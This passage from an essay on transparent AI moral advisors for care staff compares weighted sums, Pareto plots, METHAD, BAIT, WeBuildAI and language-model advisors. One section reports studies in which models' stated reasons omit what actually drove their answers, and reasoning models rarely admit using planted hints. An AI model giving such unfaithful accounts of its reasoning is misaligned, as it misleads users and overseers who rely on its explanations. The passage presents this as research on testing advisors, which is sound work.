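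Sometimes there is no switching point. If missing the dose carried no risk, the warning would score −1 − *a* and leaving the matter would score 1, so the warning would score lower whatever positive weight autonomy had. The advice "Leave the matter, however little you value autonomy" would be useful to the aide, who could not get it from the totals.

Adjustable weights, usually drawn as sliders, let the aide find the switching point, where the recommendation changes, by experiment. With seven sliders she may well miss it, or she can keep moving them until she gets the answer she wanted. Marking the switching point on each slider shows her where it is. It also makes it easier to notice when she is adjusting the weights to get a particular answer, because she can see how far she had to move from her usual setting.

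### Options that no other option beats

A system can also avoid weights by plotting the options on a chart, with one value on each axis, and applying HERA's Pareto principle. This principle drops an option if another is better on at least one value and worse on none. In the refusal case, it drops telling the supervisor and keeps both the warning and leaving the matter alone.

Such a plot can show compromises that no slider setting would recommend. Suppose the warning scores 10 for preventing harm and 0 for respecting autonomy, leaving the matter scores 0 and 10, and coming back in an hour scores 4 and 4. Coming back beats the warning only if harm has less than 40% of the total weight, and it beats leaving the matter only if harm has more than 60%. No weighting meets both conditions, so the sliders would never recommend coming back. Many people would still choose it, and the plot would at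 least show them that option.

A chart can show two values, or three at most. With more values, fewer options can be ruled out, because almost every option is best at something. An option can also be ruled out because the designer omitted the value that favours it. For example, a plot of harm against autonomy would leave out how well the supervisor knows the patient and whether a new aide needs support.

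### METHAD: a graph of causes

METHAD, which advises for or against a medical treatment, is a network rather than a sum of weighted columns, so the natural way to display it is as a graph. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, designed it to base its advice on beneficence, nonmaleficence and autonomy. They left out justice, Beauchamp and Childress's fourth principle, because what counts as a fair distribution of care varies between countries and theories.

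METHAD's user enters 20 facts about the case, such as how likely the treatment is to prolong the patient's life, whether the patient would rather live longer or live better, and how able she is to decide for herself. These facts set the starting values in a fuzzy cognitive map, a network whose nodes stand for facts or concepts and whose links have positive or negative weights. The map has 21 nodes and 54 links. The autonomy node, for example, has a positive link from the node for the patient's capacity to consent, because more capacity means more autonomy.

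The software then calculates in rounds. In each round, every node multiplies the values of the nodes that feed into it by the weights of their links and adds up the results. An S-shaped function converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, which the node passes on. When the values stop changing, the output node's value is the advice, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

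Meier and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to set the link weights. It started with random sets of weights, kept those whose advice came closest to the known answers, and combined them into new sets with occasional random changes. The answers came from 69 cases in published collections. Where a book gave no answer, the team's ethicists supplied the one they thought an ethics committee would most likely give.

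They repeatedly trained the map on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest. With an output of 0.5 or more counted as a yes, METHAD's answers matched those of the textbooks and ethicists on 92% of the cases it had trained on and 75% of new ones. Agreement on new cases ranged from 92% for refusals of treatment to 60% for futile treatment and 27% for mental health, though the last category had only three cases. This is respectable for a first attempt, but random guessing would be right about half the time on a yes-or-no question. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues add that the training cases have rather obvious answers, so METHAD may do worse on cases that people find hard.

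In early tests, METHAD did worst on cases where patients refused treatment. When competent patients refused very beneficial treatment, as Jehovah's Witnesses do with blood transfusions, its support for treating them anyway was 0.3 to 0.6 too high. Most of its training cases favoured treatment when the benefits were large and the risks small, and it had not learned that a competent patient's refusal can override these factors. Meier and colleagues added more cases in which autonomy is decisive. They found the fault by looking at METHAD's advice, and probably no one would have found it by reading the 54 weights.

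METHAD can also plot how its main concepts rise and fall from round to round. When a competent patient refuses a life-saving treatment, support for the treatment first spikes because of the medical benefit and then falls as the refusal takes effect. This order depends on how many links each number passes through, so the early spike does not mean that benefit mattered more. Readers may mistake the curve for a record of someone thinking the case over.

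*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls the cut-off at 0.5 arbitrary and says METHAD's concepts are poorly defined, so users from different cultures may read "autonomy" differently. Showing the number with the verdict helps with the cut-off, since users can see that 0.52 is a borderline case, but it doesn't clarify the concepts. Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, acknowledges that METHAD gives no arguments in words, and says the ideal tool would combine a precise number with a verbal justification. For now, he would leave real decisions to people.

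### BAIT: what colleagues would do

An aide who is unsure about a refusal might find it easier to ask what experienced colleagues would do. Behavioral Artificial Intelligence Technology (BAIT) estimates this from a choice experiment, in which researchers infer how much weight people give each factor from their decisions instead of asking them. *BAIT* (ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues, 2021) tests the method on decisions about very premature babies with a bowel disease that is fatal without surgery. Even with surgery, up to half die around the time of the operation, and over three quarters of survivors have lasting problems, so a doctor has to decide whether to recommend surgery or comfort care to the parents.

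Four specialists chose 14 factors, including the baby's birth weight, the state of the brain on ultrasound and the parents' own preference. The researchers combined these into 35 imaginary cases, and 15 doctors said for each case whether they would recommend surgery. Software then searched for the weights that best fitted the 525 answers, using this formula:

share recommending surgery = 1 / (1 + e^(−*V*))

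*V* is a constant plus the weights for all the features of the case. The weight for the parents' preference is 0 if they want comfort care, 1.73 if they are in doubt, and 2.15 if they want surgery. Because the formula describes a curve, the same weight changes the prediction by different amounts in different cases. If the model predicted 18% for a baby whose parents wanted comfort care, it would predict about 65% for the same baby if they wanted surgery. If the first prediction were 80%, the same change would add only 17 percentage points.

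The doctor sees the predicted percentage and a list of the baby's features, shown in green if they raised the figure and red if they lowered it. On average, the predictions were within 4.5 percentage points of the share of doctors who had chosen surgery. That is a good fit, but ten Broeke and colleagues measured it on the same cases they had used to estimate the weights. *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* describes the lack of evidence that such experiments match real choices as one barrier to using them in health care. Three of BAIT's five authors are also associated with Councyl, which sells it.

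A figure of 18% could mean that a few of the doctors firmly support surgery in such a case while the rest oppose it, or that all of them are unsure and lean against it. The model uses the same weights for everyone, so it cannot distinguish between the two. Parents would probably want to know which is true, and the doctors' actual answers to a similar case would show them.

BAIT also displays how important each factor is, but these figures depend on the range of cases the designers chose. Five factors account for about three quarters of the total, including birth weight at about 15% and the parents' preference, in fourth place, at 13%. Birth weight ranged from 500 to 1,500 grams. If the range had stopped at 800 grams, birth weight's share would have fallen to about 12%, below that of the parents' preference, even with the same estimated factor weights and no change in the doctors' views.

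ten Broeke and colleagues warn that if the 15 doctors share a misjudgment, it may carry over into later decisions. They see BAIT as a description of what a group of experts would do, to be read alongside guidelines on what doctors should do. This distinction is easy to lose on a screen. Yildiz (2021), in *The Human in Command*, a master's thesis with a supervisor from Councyl, explains that an organisation can fix a boundary such as 80% for reading the output as advice to go ahead. Once it does, a description of colleagues' views works as a rule. Most of the users Yildiz surveyed at two hospitals and a consulting firm felt fairly autonomous, but they rated the conditions for autonomy as even more important than they found them to be present in BAIT. There were too few of them to validate the survey.

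If an aide's screen read "70% of nurses here would warn her", a newcomer would learn something about normal practice, but not why the other 30% disagreed. Those nurses might know something about refusals that the rest had missed.

### WeBuildAI: models that vote

BAIT's figures come from doctors, and the parents appear in only two of the 14 factors: their preference and their estimated capacity to care for the child. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) involved all the groups that a decision affects. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers carry donated food to organisations that can use it. Each delivery involves a trade-off between efficiency, such as a short drive for the volunteer, and fair distribution of donations.

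Over a year, donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a computer model of their own views. When a donation comes in, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the software combines the rankings by the Borda rule, which gives a recipient more points the higher it is ranked. The system explains its recommendation to the staff, who make the decision.

Participants felt confident that their models represented them, and they trusted the combined system and thought it fair, though people who have helped to design a system may be inclined to like it. In tests on past donations, the combined system distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions, which suggests that making such a model can be worthwhile even if nobody uses it to vote.

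A points total can hide what most voters prefer. Suppose a care home combined five models of people's views on how to respond to a patient's refusal. Three rank leaving the matter first, the warning second and telling the supervisor last. The other two rank the warning first, telling the supervisor second and leaving the matter last. If a first place earns 2 points and a second place earns 1, the warning gets 7 points, leaving the matter gets 6 and telling the supervisor gets 2. The system would recommend a warning, although three of the five models rank leaving the matter first. No model ranks telling the supervisor first, yet removing that option would change the recommendation, because leaving the matter would then beat the warning by 3 to 2.

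To keep this from misleading anyone, the home could show how many models prefer each option when the options are compared directly. It could also show which group each model belongs to, because neither points nor percentages reveal a conflict such as "all the managers would warn her and all the patients would leave her alone." Someone still has to decide how many models each group gets, and in a care home that largely determines the result.

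### Values without a common scale

A weighted sum assumes that harm and autonomy can be traded off at a fixed rate. Joseph Raz denied in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that all values can be traded off this way. He argued that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either.

A common way to test whether two options are equal is to improve one slightly. Suppose the aide thinks neither the warning nor leaving the matter is better. If they were equal, a slightly gentler warning would be better than leaving the matter. She may still not think so, which would mean the original options were not equal. Ruth Chang, who has written about such cases since the 1990s, argues that people can compare options that share no unit of value. She thinks the options may be "on a par", a relation different from being better, worse or equal.

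Sliders cannot represent this view, because any small improvement to one of two tied options makes the system recommend it. At the switching point, the warning and leaving the matter both total −1. If gentler wording raised the warning's total by 0.1, the system would recommend the warning. Some philosophers reply that the sliders are right, and that the aide either does not know which option is better or has no precise idea of what "better" means here. Feeling torn does not settle this dispute, so a designer has reason not to build either answer into the screen.

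Even if Raz is right, the aide does not have to choose at random. Parker (2025), in *Moral craft*, describes a religious woman who believes that abortion is wrong and who is devoted to a child with severe disabilities. When she learns that her second pregnancy is affected by the same disorder, she reflects for a long time and then ends it, because she could not care well for both children. She feels some regret but thinks she chose correctly. Parker takes the case as evidence that people can use reason to choose between different values without a master value to measure them by. If he is right, a screen could help by showing what each option gives up, so the aide knows what she may owe the patient afterwards, such as an apology or a longer visit.

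Someone with a duty-based view may object to the sliders for another reason. To her, a competent refusal rules out certain acts rather than lowering their score. Robert Nozick called such limits on what people may do in pursuit of any goal "side constraints". In a weighted sum, other values can still outweigh autonomy, even when its weight is large. With *a* at 3, leaving the matter comes out ahead in the illustration, but if the weight of harm rises from 2 to 3, the warning does again. Parker notes that in Britain a competent adult has a legal right to refuse even life-saving treatment, however much it would benefit them.

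#### Hard limits

A system can enforce a prohibition as Arkin's governor does, by removing forbidden options before it scores the rest. The screen could show the forbidden options crossed out with the reason, for example "Hiding the tablet in her food: not permitted, because she is competent and has refused." A rule against overriding competent refusals would have prevented METHAD's early mistakes about them without new training cases.

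Hard limits depend on yes-or-no facts, which are often unavailable. Clinicians usually declare a patient either capable of deciding or not, but METHAD's screen also offers "marginally" and "moderately" capable. If the limit applies whenever the patient might be competent, staff could hardly ever treat a confused patient who protests. If it applies only above some probability, the designer has to choose that number by judging how bad it is to override a competent patient compared with neglecting a confused one. The trade-off is then built into the number, where the aide is less likely to see it.

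Limits can also conflict. A home might forbid staff to pressure competent patients and also forbid them to leave a serious risk unaddressed, which could rule out every option in the refusal case. The system should then show the aide which rules conflict. If it went back to using weights without showing this, it would be trading off two rules that it had presented as absolute.

#### Ranges

An aide who can't give one weight for autonomy may be able to give a range. If her range is 0.5 to 1.5, the recommendation in the illustration is the warning throughout, so the exact weight doesn't matter. If her range is 1 to 3, the recommendation changes within it, and the screen can show both recommendations and the weight at which the change happens.

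Ranges also suit the aide who is not swayed by a small improvement. When two options are on a par, a slight improvement to one should not make it the winner. Adding 0.1 to the warning moves the switching point from 2 to 2.1, which is still between 1 and 3, so the system still finds no winner.

Ranges fail when they are too wide, because the system then returns "it depends" for almost everything, and someone has to decide how wide is too wide. They also still put all values on a common scale, only less precisely. A duty-based user who thinks that no benefit could justify an act would need a range with no upper end, which amounts to a hard limit.

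#### "No ranking" as an answer

The system can also decline to rank two options, but it should still report the comparisons it can make. In the refusal case, it could recommend the warning to the aide over telling the supervisor, and show that it does not rank the warning against leaving the matter alone. This helps her more than a screen that just reads "no recommendation".

The aide needs to know why the screen shows no ranking. If the record doesn't show which medicine the patient refused, she can check the bottle. If the values have no common measure, more facts won't help, and she has to decide which reasons to act on. If the screen showed the same message in both cases, some aides would look for information that doesn't exist and others would give up too early.

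If the aide does nothing in the meantime, the patient goes without her medicine, so "no ranking" in practice favours inaction. As with personalised verdicts, a patient's treatment may also depend on which aide is on duty.

Parker discusses one way of handling this in a higher-stakes setting, disputes about life support for very ill children. The ethicists Dominic Wilkinson and Julian Savulescu studied these disputes and rejected the requirement that the whole clinical team agree. They would allow a lawful decision if at least one informed team member supports it after proper reflection and discussion and would take over the child's care. A moral advisor could similarly show a range of acceptable decisions and ask the aide to record her reason for choosing one. But the procedure also allows a family to get what it wants by finding one willing doctor, and in a care home the aide herself may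 be the one willing person.

### Defaults, order and wording

A slider needs a starting value. If the designer sets autonomy to 1, an aide who never moves the slider will read "warn", and if the designer sets it to 3, she will read "leave the matter". Defaults can have a large effect even on serious choices. In an online experiment that Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003, 82% of people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt out, compared with 42% when they had to opt in. An advisor could avoid setting a starting weight by first showing the aide the switching point and asking which side of it she is on.

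The wording of a trade-off can also affect what people choose. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when the description was that 400 people would die, although the outcome was the same. On the aide's screen, "a warning prevents harm" and "without a warning she may come to harm" could also differ in their effects. Arriaga and co-authors varied the carer's own words in much this way in their study of the refusal case.

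Colour, like wording, can imply a judgement. BAIT uses green for features that raised the predicted support for surgery and red for those that lowered it, so parents' wish for comfort care can appear in red, and a reader may think something is wrong with that wish. Blue and orange would show the same information without implying this.

Designers also affect the result by how they divide up the values. Decision analysts have found that people tend to give a value more total weight when it appears as several items than when it appears as one. If the screen lists "risk of a clot", "pain" and "a longer stay in hospital" separately but has a single line for autonomy, the aide is likely to give harm more weight because of the layout. Lee and colleagues similarly found that the way they had people build their models may have influenced the resulting beliefs.

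The order of cases and options can also sway experts. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. Shuffling the options each time would spread the effect evenly, but an aide in a hurry may then press the wrong button. On a ward, a fixed order is probably safer, provided that the home knows the order can influence choices.

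The home can test whether the slider's starting position affects decisions. It could give half the staff a slider that starts at 1 and the other half one that starts at 3, describe the same invented patient to everyone, and compare their decisions. If the two groups decide differently, the starting position is changing some of those decisions.

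## Can language models give a truthful account of their moral advice?

The aide can use a chat advisor without setting any sliders. She types "My patient won't take her blood thinner. Should I warn her?" and reads a few paragraphs about the risk of a clot and the patient's right to refuse. She can ask follow-up questions, and most people would find the replies easier to read than a table of duty scores.

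It is harder to tell whether the replies are faithful. The care robot's explanation gives the clause that led the robot to choose the warning, and anyone can check the subtraction. A language model computes its advice from billions of learned numbers and generates its reasons by the same process. Its training rewards reasons that read well, but nothing ensures that they match what determined the advice.

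### Three kinds of pluralism

A model can at least show the aide several values, whereas Delphi returned a single verdict. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways of doing this. A model with Overton pluralism covers the range of reasonable views in one answer, so the aide would read the cases for and against a warning. A model with steerable pluralism answers from the viewpoint the user requests, such as that of a Confucian nurse. A model with distributional pluralism gives answers in the same proportions as a given population, so if 70% of nurses would warn the patient, it recommends a warning 70% of the time.

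Distributional pluralism suits opinion research better than advice, because two aides who asked about the same patient could get opposite answers by chance. Neither would learn that nurses disagree unless the model also gave the percentages. Steerable pluralism helps an aide who already knows which viewpoint she wants. Overton pluralism fits decision support best because it shows her the reasonable views and leaves the choice to her, though somebody has to decide which views are reasonable.

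### VISPA: one value at a time

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can produce all three kinds of answer. The system starts with 31 values. Ten come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values, such as security and benevolence, and seven are moral theories, including Ubuntu and Confucianism. The others include cultural dimensions and values such as face and karma, which Western lists tend to omit. For each question, the system scores the relevance of every value using a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then keeps the top six.

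VISPA then activates these values inside a language model. As the model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Zheng and colleagues collected pairs of texts that differ only in their stance on a value, and used them to find a direction in the numbers that separates support from opposition. While the model writes, VISPA pushes its activations in that direction:

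new activation = old activation + strength × direction

For each question, VISPA tries to use the weakest push that brings out the value. The model writes a separate comment for each value, because pushing it towards several at once makes its text unstable. Another model then summarises the comments for an Overton answer, uses the most relevant one for a steerable answer, or combines them into percentages for a distributional answer.

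Zheng and colleagues tested VISPA on VITAL, a collection of health questions that involve conflicting values. Its Overton answers covered between 31% and 44% of the values listed for each situation, depending on which model wrote the summary. When ChatGPT wrote it, coverage was 35%, up from about 27% without VISPA. A rival method, which asks a model to play different characters, did better with two of the seven summarising models. Two volunteers compared answers to 100 situations and preferred VISPA's to the unaided model's in 84% of comparisons. They judged which answer better reflected plural values, not whether it would help someone decide.

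The low coverage partly reflects which values VISPA selects. When asked whether to destroy an oil rig to save 100 babies from cancer, it chose benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. It left out property rights and environmental protection, which are both on the reference list for that question.

VISPA's labels are more trustworthy than a model's own description of its values. The deontology direction did help produce any comment labelled "deontology", and random directions worked much worse in Zheng and colleagues' tests. But they did not examine what the direction represents inside the model. It might be talk about rules, which often accompanies deontology but is not the same thing. The summarising model can also give one comment more weight than another, and the labels don't record why.

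### CREA: several models argue

Kim and Ahn try to make deliberation visible with CREA (Cognitive–Reflective Equilibration Architecture), an advisor that works through up to 20 steps in four stages. It begins with an intuitive judgment about the dilemma and checks this against ethical principles. If the two agree, CREA goes straight to the final review. If they conflict, it explores alternatives and scores the considerations for and against each possible judgment. It then adopts a judgment whose support exceeds its opposition by at least 30 points, or makes a further adjustment if none has that lead. In the final stage, it reviews the result for consistency, justification and likely outcomes.

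The more elaborate versions consult five commercial models at five of the steps. One model drafts a response, the other four independently write their own, and the first merges the responses and notes which model contributed each view. The most elaborate version can also look up ethical theories and CREA's past deliberations.

Kim and Ahn compared four configurations: one model working alone, one model with the steps divided among specialised roles, five models, and five models with the two reference collections. Each configuration ran 500 times, with each of the five models leading five rounds on each of 20 dilemmas. Dividing the work among roles did not improve the advice. Five models with the reference collections scored 0.21 points higher than one model working alone on justifiability and 0.12 higher on consistency, both on five-point scales. They scored 0.47 lower on how well they carried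 out the steps, but this comparison is unfair because the scorers saw the lone model's steps together and the other configurations' steps one at a time. The average over all four measures hardly differed.

The same five language models, rather than human ethicists, scored the advice in every run of this comparison. All five had helped write the advice from the five-model configurations, but only one had written the single model's advice. If models score their own text higher, as some research suggests, the comparison favours the five-model configurations.

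Scores from models can also be unstable. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several models rate how strongly texts support or oppose a value, from −10 to 10. In 48% of cases, the ratings were positive from one model and negative from another. Having the models rank texts against each other reduced this to 29%. Humans may be stricter than models. In an earlier study of CREA's 20-step procedure, five human experts gave 25 runs an average of 3.85 out of 5, while models gave a larger set an average of 4.25.

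CREA's log gives a faithful account of some of its decisions. The 30-point rule is ordinary program code, so "CREA adopted this judgment because it led by 42 points" would be true. But a language model generated the scores behind that lead, and the log can't show why the model gave a score of 70 instead of 50.

### Which values win in practice

Researchers can also examine a model's choices instead of its statements about its values. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums on careers, friendship, and questions put to men or to women. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o labelled the main value behind each option, and two of the researchers accepted 92% of the 800 labels they checked. The team then grouped the 2,288 different labels under four headings: growth,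 security, achievement and connection.

Three models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash, picked an option in every dilemma without giving reasons. For each model, Chen and colleagues calculated how often it chose each value over each of the others and averaged the results. If 200 dilemmas set growth against connection and a model chose growth in 120, growth's rate against connection would be 0.6. All three models favoured connection least, by a statistically significant margin. Growth also ranked above security in all three, but its lead over achievement was not significant.

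A model with these tendencies could write even-handed paragraphs about choosing between a career and an ailing mother, then recommend the career more often than those paragraphs would lead a reader to expect. The study doesn't establish that the models undervalue care, because people often ask about friendships that are going badly, and leaving may be the better choice in many of them. Showing a bias would require comparing the models' choices with those of thoughtful people who had read the same posts. The study also assigned each option only one value, although in the refusal case a warning serves both the patient's safety and her chance to reconsider.

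### Explaining before or after the verdict

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, based on the text before it. If it gives its verdict first, the explanation that follows cannot have caused the verdict. The explanation may still be true if the same features of the case led to both, but it may also be a defence of the verdict already written. If the explanation comes first, it can influence the verdict, though the model may already have been more likely to give one answer before it wrote the explanation.

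van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested whether the order matters. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models assigned the blame to the writer, the other party, both or neither. The main test asked for a verdict and then an explanation. On 100 of the original posts, the researchers also reversed that order, or moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers normally put them.

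| Model | Verdict varied when the same request was repeated | Verdict changed when the explanation came first | Verdict changed when the instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 30% | 21% |

On average, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts. In a larger sample that included edited posts, it also raised the share of cases in which the models blamed both parties or neither from 15.2% to 20.5%.

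The table somewhat exaggerates the effect of order because the figures for repeated requests come from the full collection, while those for order come from the 100 posts. More than half the verdicts in the full collection blamed the other party, and those verdicts are the most stable. The 100 posts had equal numbers of each kind of verdict. Reordering would probably change fewer verdicts on typical posts, but the gap for GPT-4.1, from 3.9% to 21%, seems too wide for the choice of posts to explain fully.

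These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be steadier. Longer reasoning did not remove the problem in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, where four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts. The researchers could read the reasoning of some of these models, and they looked for places where the model rechecked its conclusion. When a model rechecked under every way of asking, the verdicts agreed in only 38% of cases, compared with 76% when it never rechecked. The most likely reason is that hard cases prompt more rechecking, so an aide who reads "but wait, let me consider her autonomy again" should take it as a sign of a hard case, not as a reason to trust the answer more.

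### Is there a ranking to report?

A model can report how it ranks conflicting values only if it has a ranking. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' choices are transitive, meaning that they never form a circle like the one in the kidney example.

The researchers had five models compare short descriptions of wrongdoing, each violating one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or not causing physical harm. They used six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They measured the probability that the model's first word would pick each option, instead of asking repeatedly.

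In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the more probable choice in every pair. There were only eight sets in which the model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability throughout. Wasson and colleagues also checked whether a model was switching between several consistent rankings, as someone torn between ethical frameworks might, but only 13 sets fitted that description. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

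Reversing the order within the pairs changed the ranking, or the places where it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second least serious. This can be compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that models kept 92.5% of their choices when the two options swapped places. A model can be fairly steady on single questions and still have no stable ranking of values, because seven principles make 21 pairs and one changed choice is enough to alter a ranking. If each choice had an independent 92.5% chance of surviving the swap, all 21 would survive only about 19% of the time, which is not far from the 4 in 30 that Wasson and colleagues found.

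Averaging hides how much a model's rankings vary between sets. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of those four, the average ranking did not match the ranking in any individual set. A developer who published such an average as "this model's values" would be describing a pattern that the model's individual answers do not follow.

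The models answered without reasoning first, so the result may not hold for an advisor that deliberates. Still, an aide should treat a chat advisor's statement "I rank preventing harm above autonomy" as a claim about one answer at most. The care robot's principle lets her predict what the robot will do for the next patient, but the advisor's statement may not let her predict its next answer.

### How to test a stated reason

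Suppose the chat advisor recommends a warning "because missing a blood thinner could cause a clot". A tester can change the blood thinner to a vitamin tablet, keep everything else the same, and run each version many times, because answers vary by chance. If the model recommends a warning in 18 of 20 runs for the blood thinner and 4 of 20 for the vitamin, the stated reason made a large difference. If it still recommends a warning in 17 of 20 runs for the vitamin, the risk of a clot probably had little to do with the advice.

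Even then, the explanation might still be true, because a second reason may have been enough on its own to produce the advice, such as a rule that carers should always mention a missed dose. The tester would have to remove both reasons. She should also change details that the explanation does not mention, such as the patient's age or the aide's own opinion. If changing one of them changes the advice, the explanation has left out something that mattered.

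One of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's examples comes close to such a test. A man questions his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea because caffeine often gives her severe anxiety. At first, three of the four models blamed neither of them. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic", and DeepSeek V3 wrote that he should have respected her autonomy. But he had interfered with her choice to the same extent in both versions. His confidence may be a fair reason to judge him more harshly, since it suggests he has not listened to her, but then a faithful explanation would mention it.

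Researchers have run more systematic tests on other kinds of questions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and justified the choice with plausible arguments that did not mention the pattern. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Katie Matton and colleagues used a method closer to the aide's case. They changed individual facts in a question, measured how much each one affected the answer, and compared this with the facts cited in the explanation. Some explanations omitted the influence of social stereotypes, and some explanations of medical answers misstated which evidence had affected the answer.

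Reasoning models have the same weakness. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. None of these studies tested advice on moral dilemmas, which usually have no correct answer. But the method only requires comparing what a model does before and after a change to the prompt, so a care home could use it to test a chat advisor before letting staff rely on it.

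### How much of the machine should people understand?

These tests do not examine the model's inner workings. In *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023) argue that how interpretable a system needs to be depends on its design, size and purpose. They propose four levels of interpretability, ordered roughly by how hard they are to build. The lowest is a black box, which offers no account of its workings. The second is a black box with explanations added afterwards. The third is algorithmic transparency, a formal understanding of how the system learns. The highest is decomposability, which lets people understand every part of the model and follow each major decision step by step.

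Vijayaraghavan and Badea see interpretability mainly as a tool for finding and correcting errors. They think people can trust some moral systems without transparency if those systems combine principles set by people with what they learn from examples, because people can then check the answers against the principles. This check helps when the principles give a clear answer, but in the refusal case "prevent harm" and "respect autonomy" support different answers, so either answer is consistent with one of them.

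A chat advisor that explains its verdict is on the second level. CREA records every step, but a black box carries out most of them, so it does not belong any higher. The care robot comes much closer to the highest level. The third level would do little for the aide, since a proof about how a model learns would not show her why it recommended a warning tonight. It matters more to her that she can test the advisor's reasons than where the advisor falls on this scale.

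The double-standard objection comes up here too, because people also give their reasons after the fact. Vijayaraghavan and Badea mention the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that people usually make moral judgments quickly and emotionally, then look for arguments to support them. In an experiment published in 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg secretly reversed the meaning of moral statements that people had just rated, then asked them to explain their ratings. About 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of their original position.

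This is a good reason not to treat human explanations as reports of what happened in someone's mind. But the reason a nurse gives also binds her to some extent, even if she thought of it afterwards. If she tells her colleagues that she let a patient skip a tablet because the patient was competent, they will expect her to respect the next competent refusal, and they can complain if she doesn't. A chat advisor that gives the same reason may recommend the opposite in its next conversation, and nobody will notice unless they compare the two. On the other hand, nobody can ask a nurse about the same patient 40 times with one fact changed. This is easy to do with software, so it is reasonable to require it of chat advisors even though people could not meet the same requirement.

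### What developers publish

Developers now publish some of the rules they want their models to follow, though a model may behave differently. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tell models to answer moral questions with relevant context, such as laws, social norms and cultural differences, and generally without taking a stance. They make an exception for clear violations of basic human rights, so a model asked whether slavery is wrong should say that it is.

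The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 similarly says that Claude, like a mediator or civil servant, should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. If someone asks for its view, Claude may decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. This restraint applies only to questions on which informed people reasonably disagree, and the constitution warns against false balance. It also says that the reasoning Claude writes before an answer should reflect the true reasoning behind its behaviour. In the experiments with hints, an earlier Claude model fell far short of that goal.

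Neither rule determines what a chat advisor should tell the aide. Most clinicians agree that a competent adult may refuse medicine, but they may disagree about how hard a carer should press someone who refuses. A model has to distinguish the contested part of the question from the rest. An aide who reads a balanced answer cannot tell whether the balance reflects real disagreement or a developer's wish to avoid taking sides.

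A model can also favour one party by withholding judgement. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models only the Reddit post, without asking for a verdict, 21% of the replies assigned no blame. The share that blamed the writer alone fell from 38% to 9%, and the models mostly offered support and practical advice. Another model sorted these replies into categories. Two people who checked a sample often disagreed about the exact category, but in 89% of cases they agreed on whether the reply blamed the writer. An aide who describes how she handled a refusal may get a similarly gentle answer. She could easily read it as approval, although the same model might have blamed her if she had asked for a verdict.

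### The moral view behind a refusal

A model's moral position is clearer when it declines a request. Wester, Lee and van Berkel (2023), in *Moral Transparency as a Mitigator of Moral Bias in Conversational User Interfaces*, criticise stock replies such as "as an AI language model, I cannot say". Designers decide which requests a chatbot turns down, so their moral views shape its refusals, but a stock reply makes a refusal look like a technical limit. Wester and colleagues want chatbots to make the designers' view explicit. They compare a chatbot that refuses a request to a guide dog trained to disobey unsafe commands, and add that the user must be able to see why the chatbot refused.

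Wester and colleagues support the idea with invented conversations rather than an experiment. Their main example is a user who calls climate change a sham and wind turbines a waste of money. In one suggested reply, the chatbot tells him that he knows this is untrue and asks whether he cares about the next generation. This reveals a moral view, but it also accuses him of lying and mixes a factual claim about the climate with a moral claim about what people owe their descendants. A user could reasonably accept the facts and still object to the spending. They also suggest letting users choose among styles of reply, which would change how the chatbot disagrees but wouldn't necessarily show users whose view it expresses.

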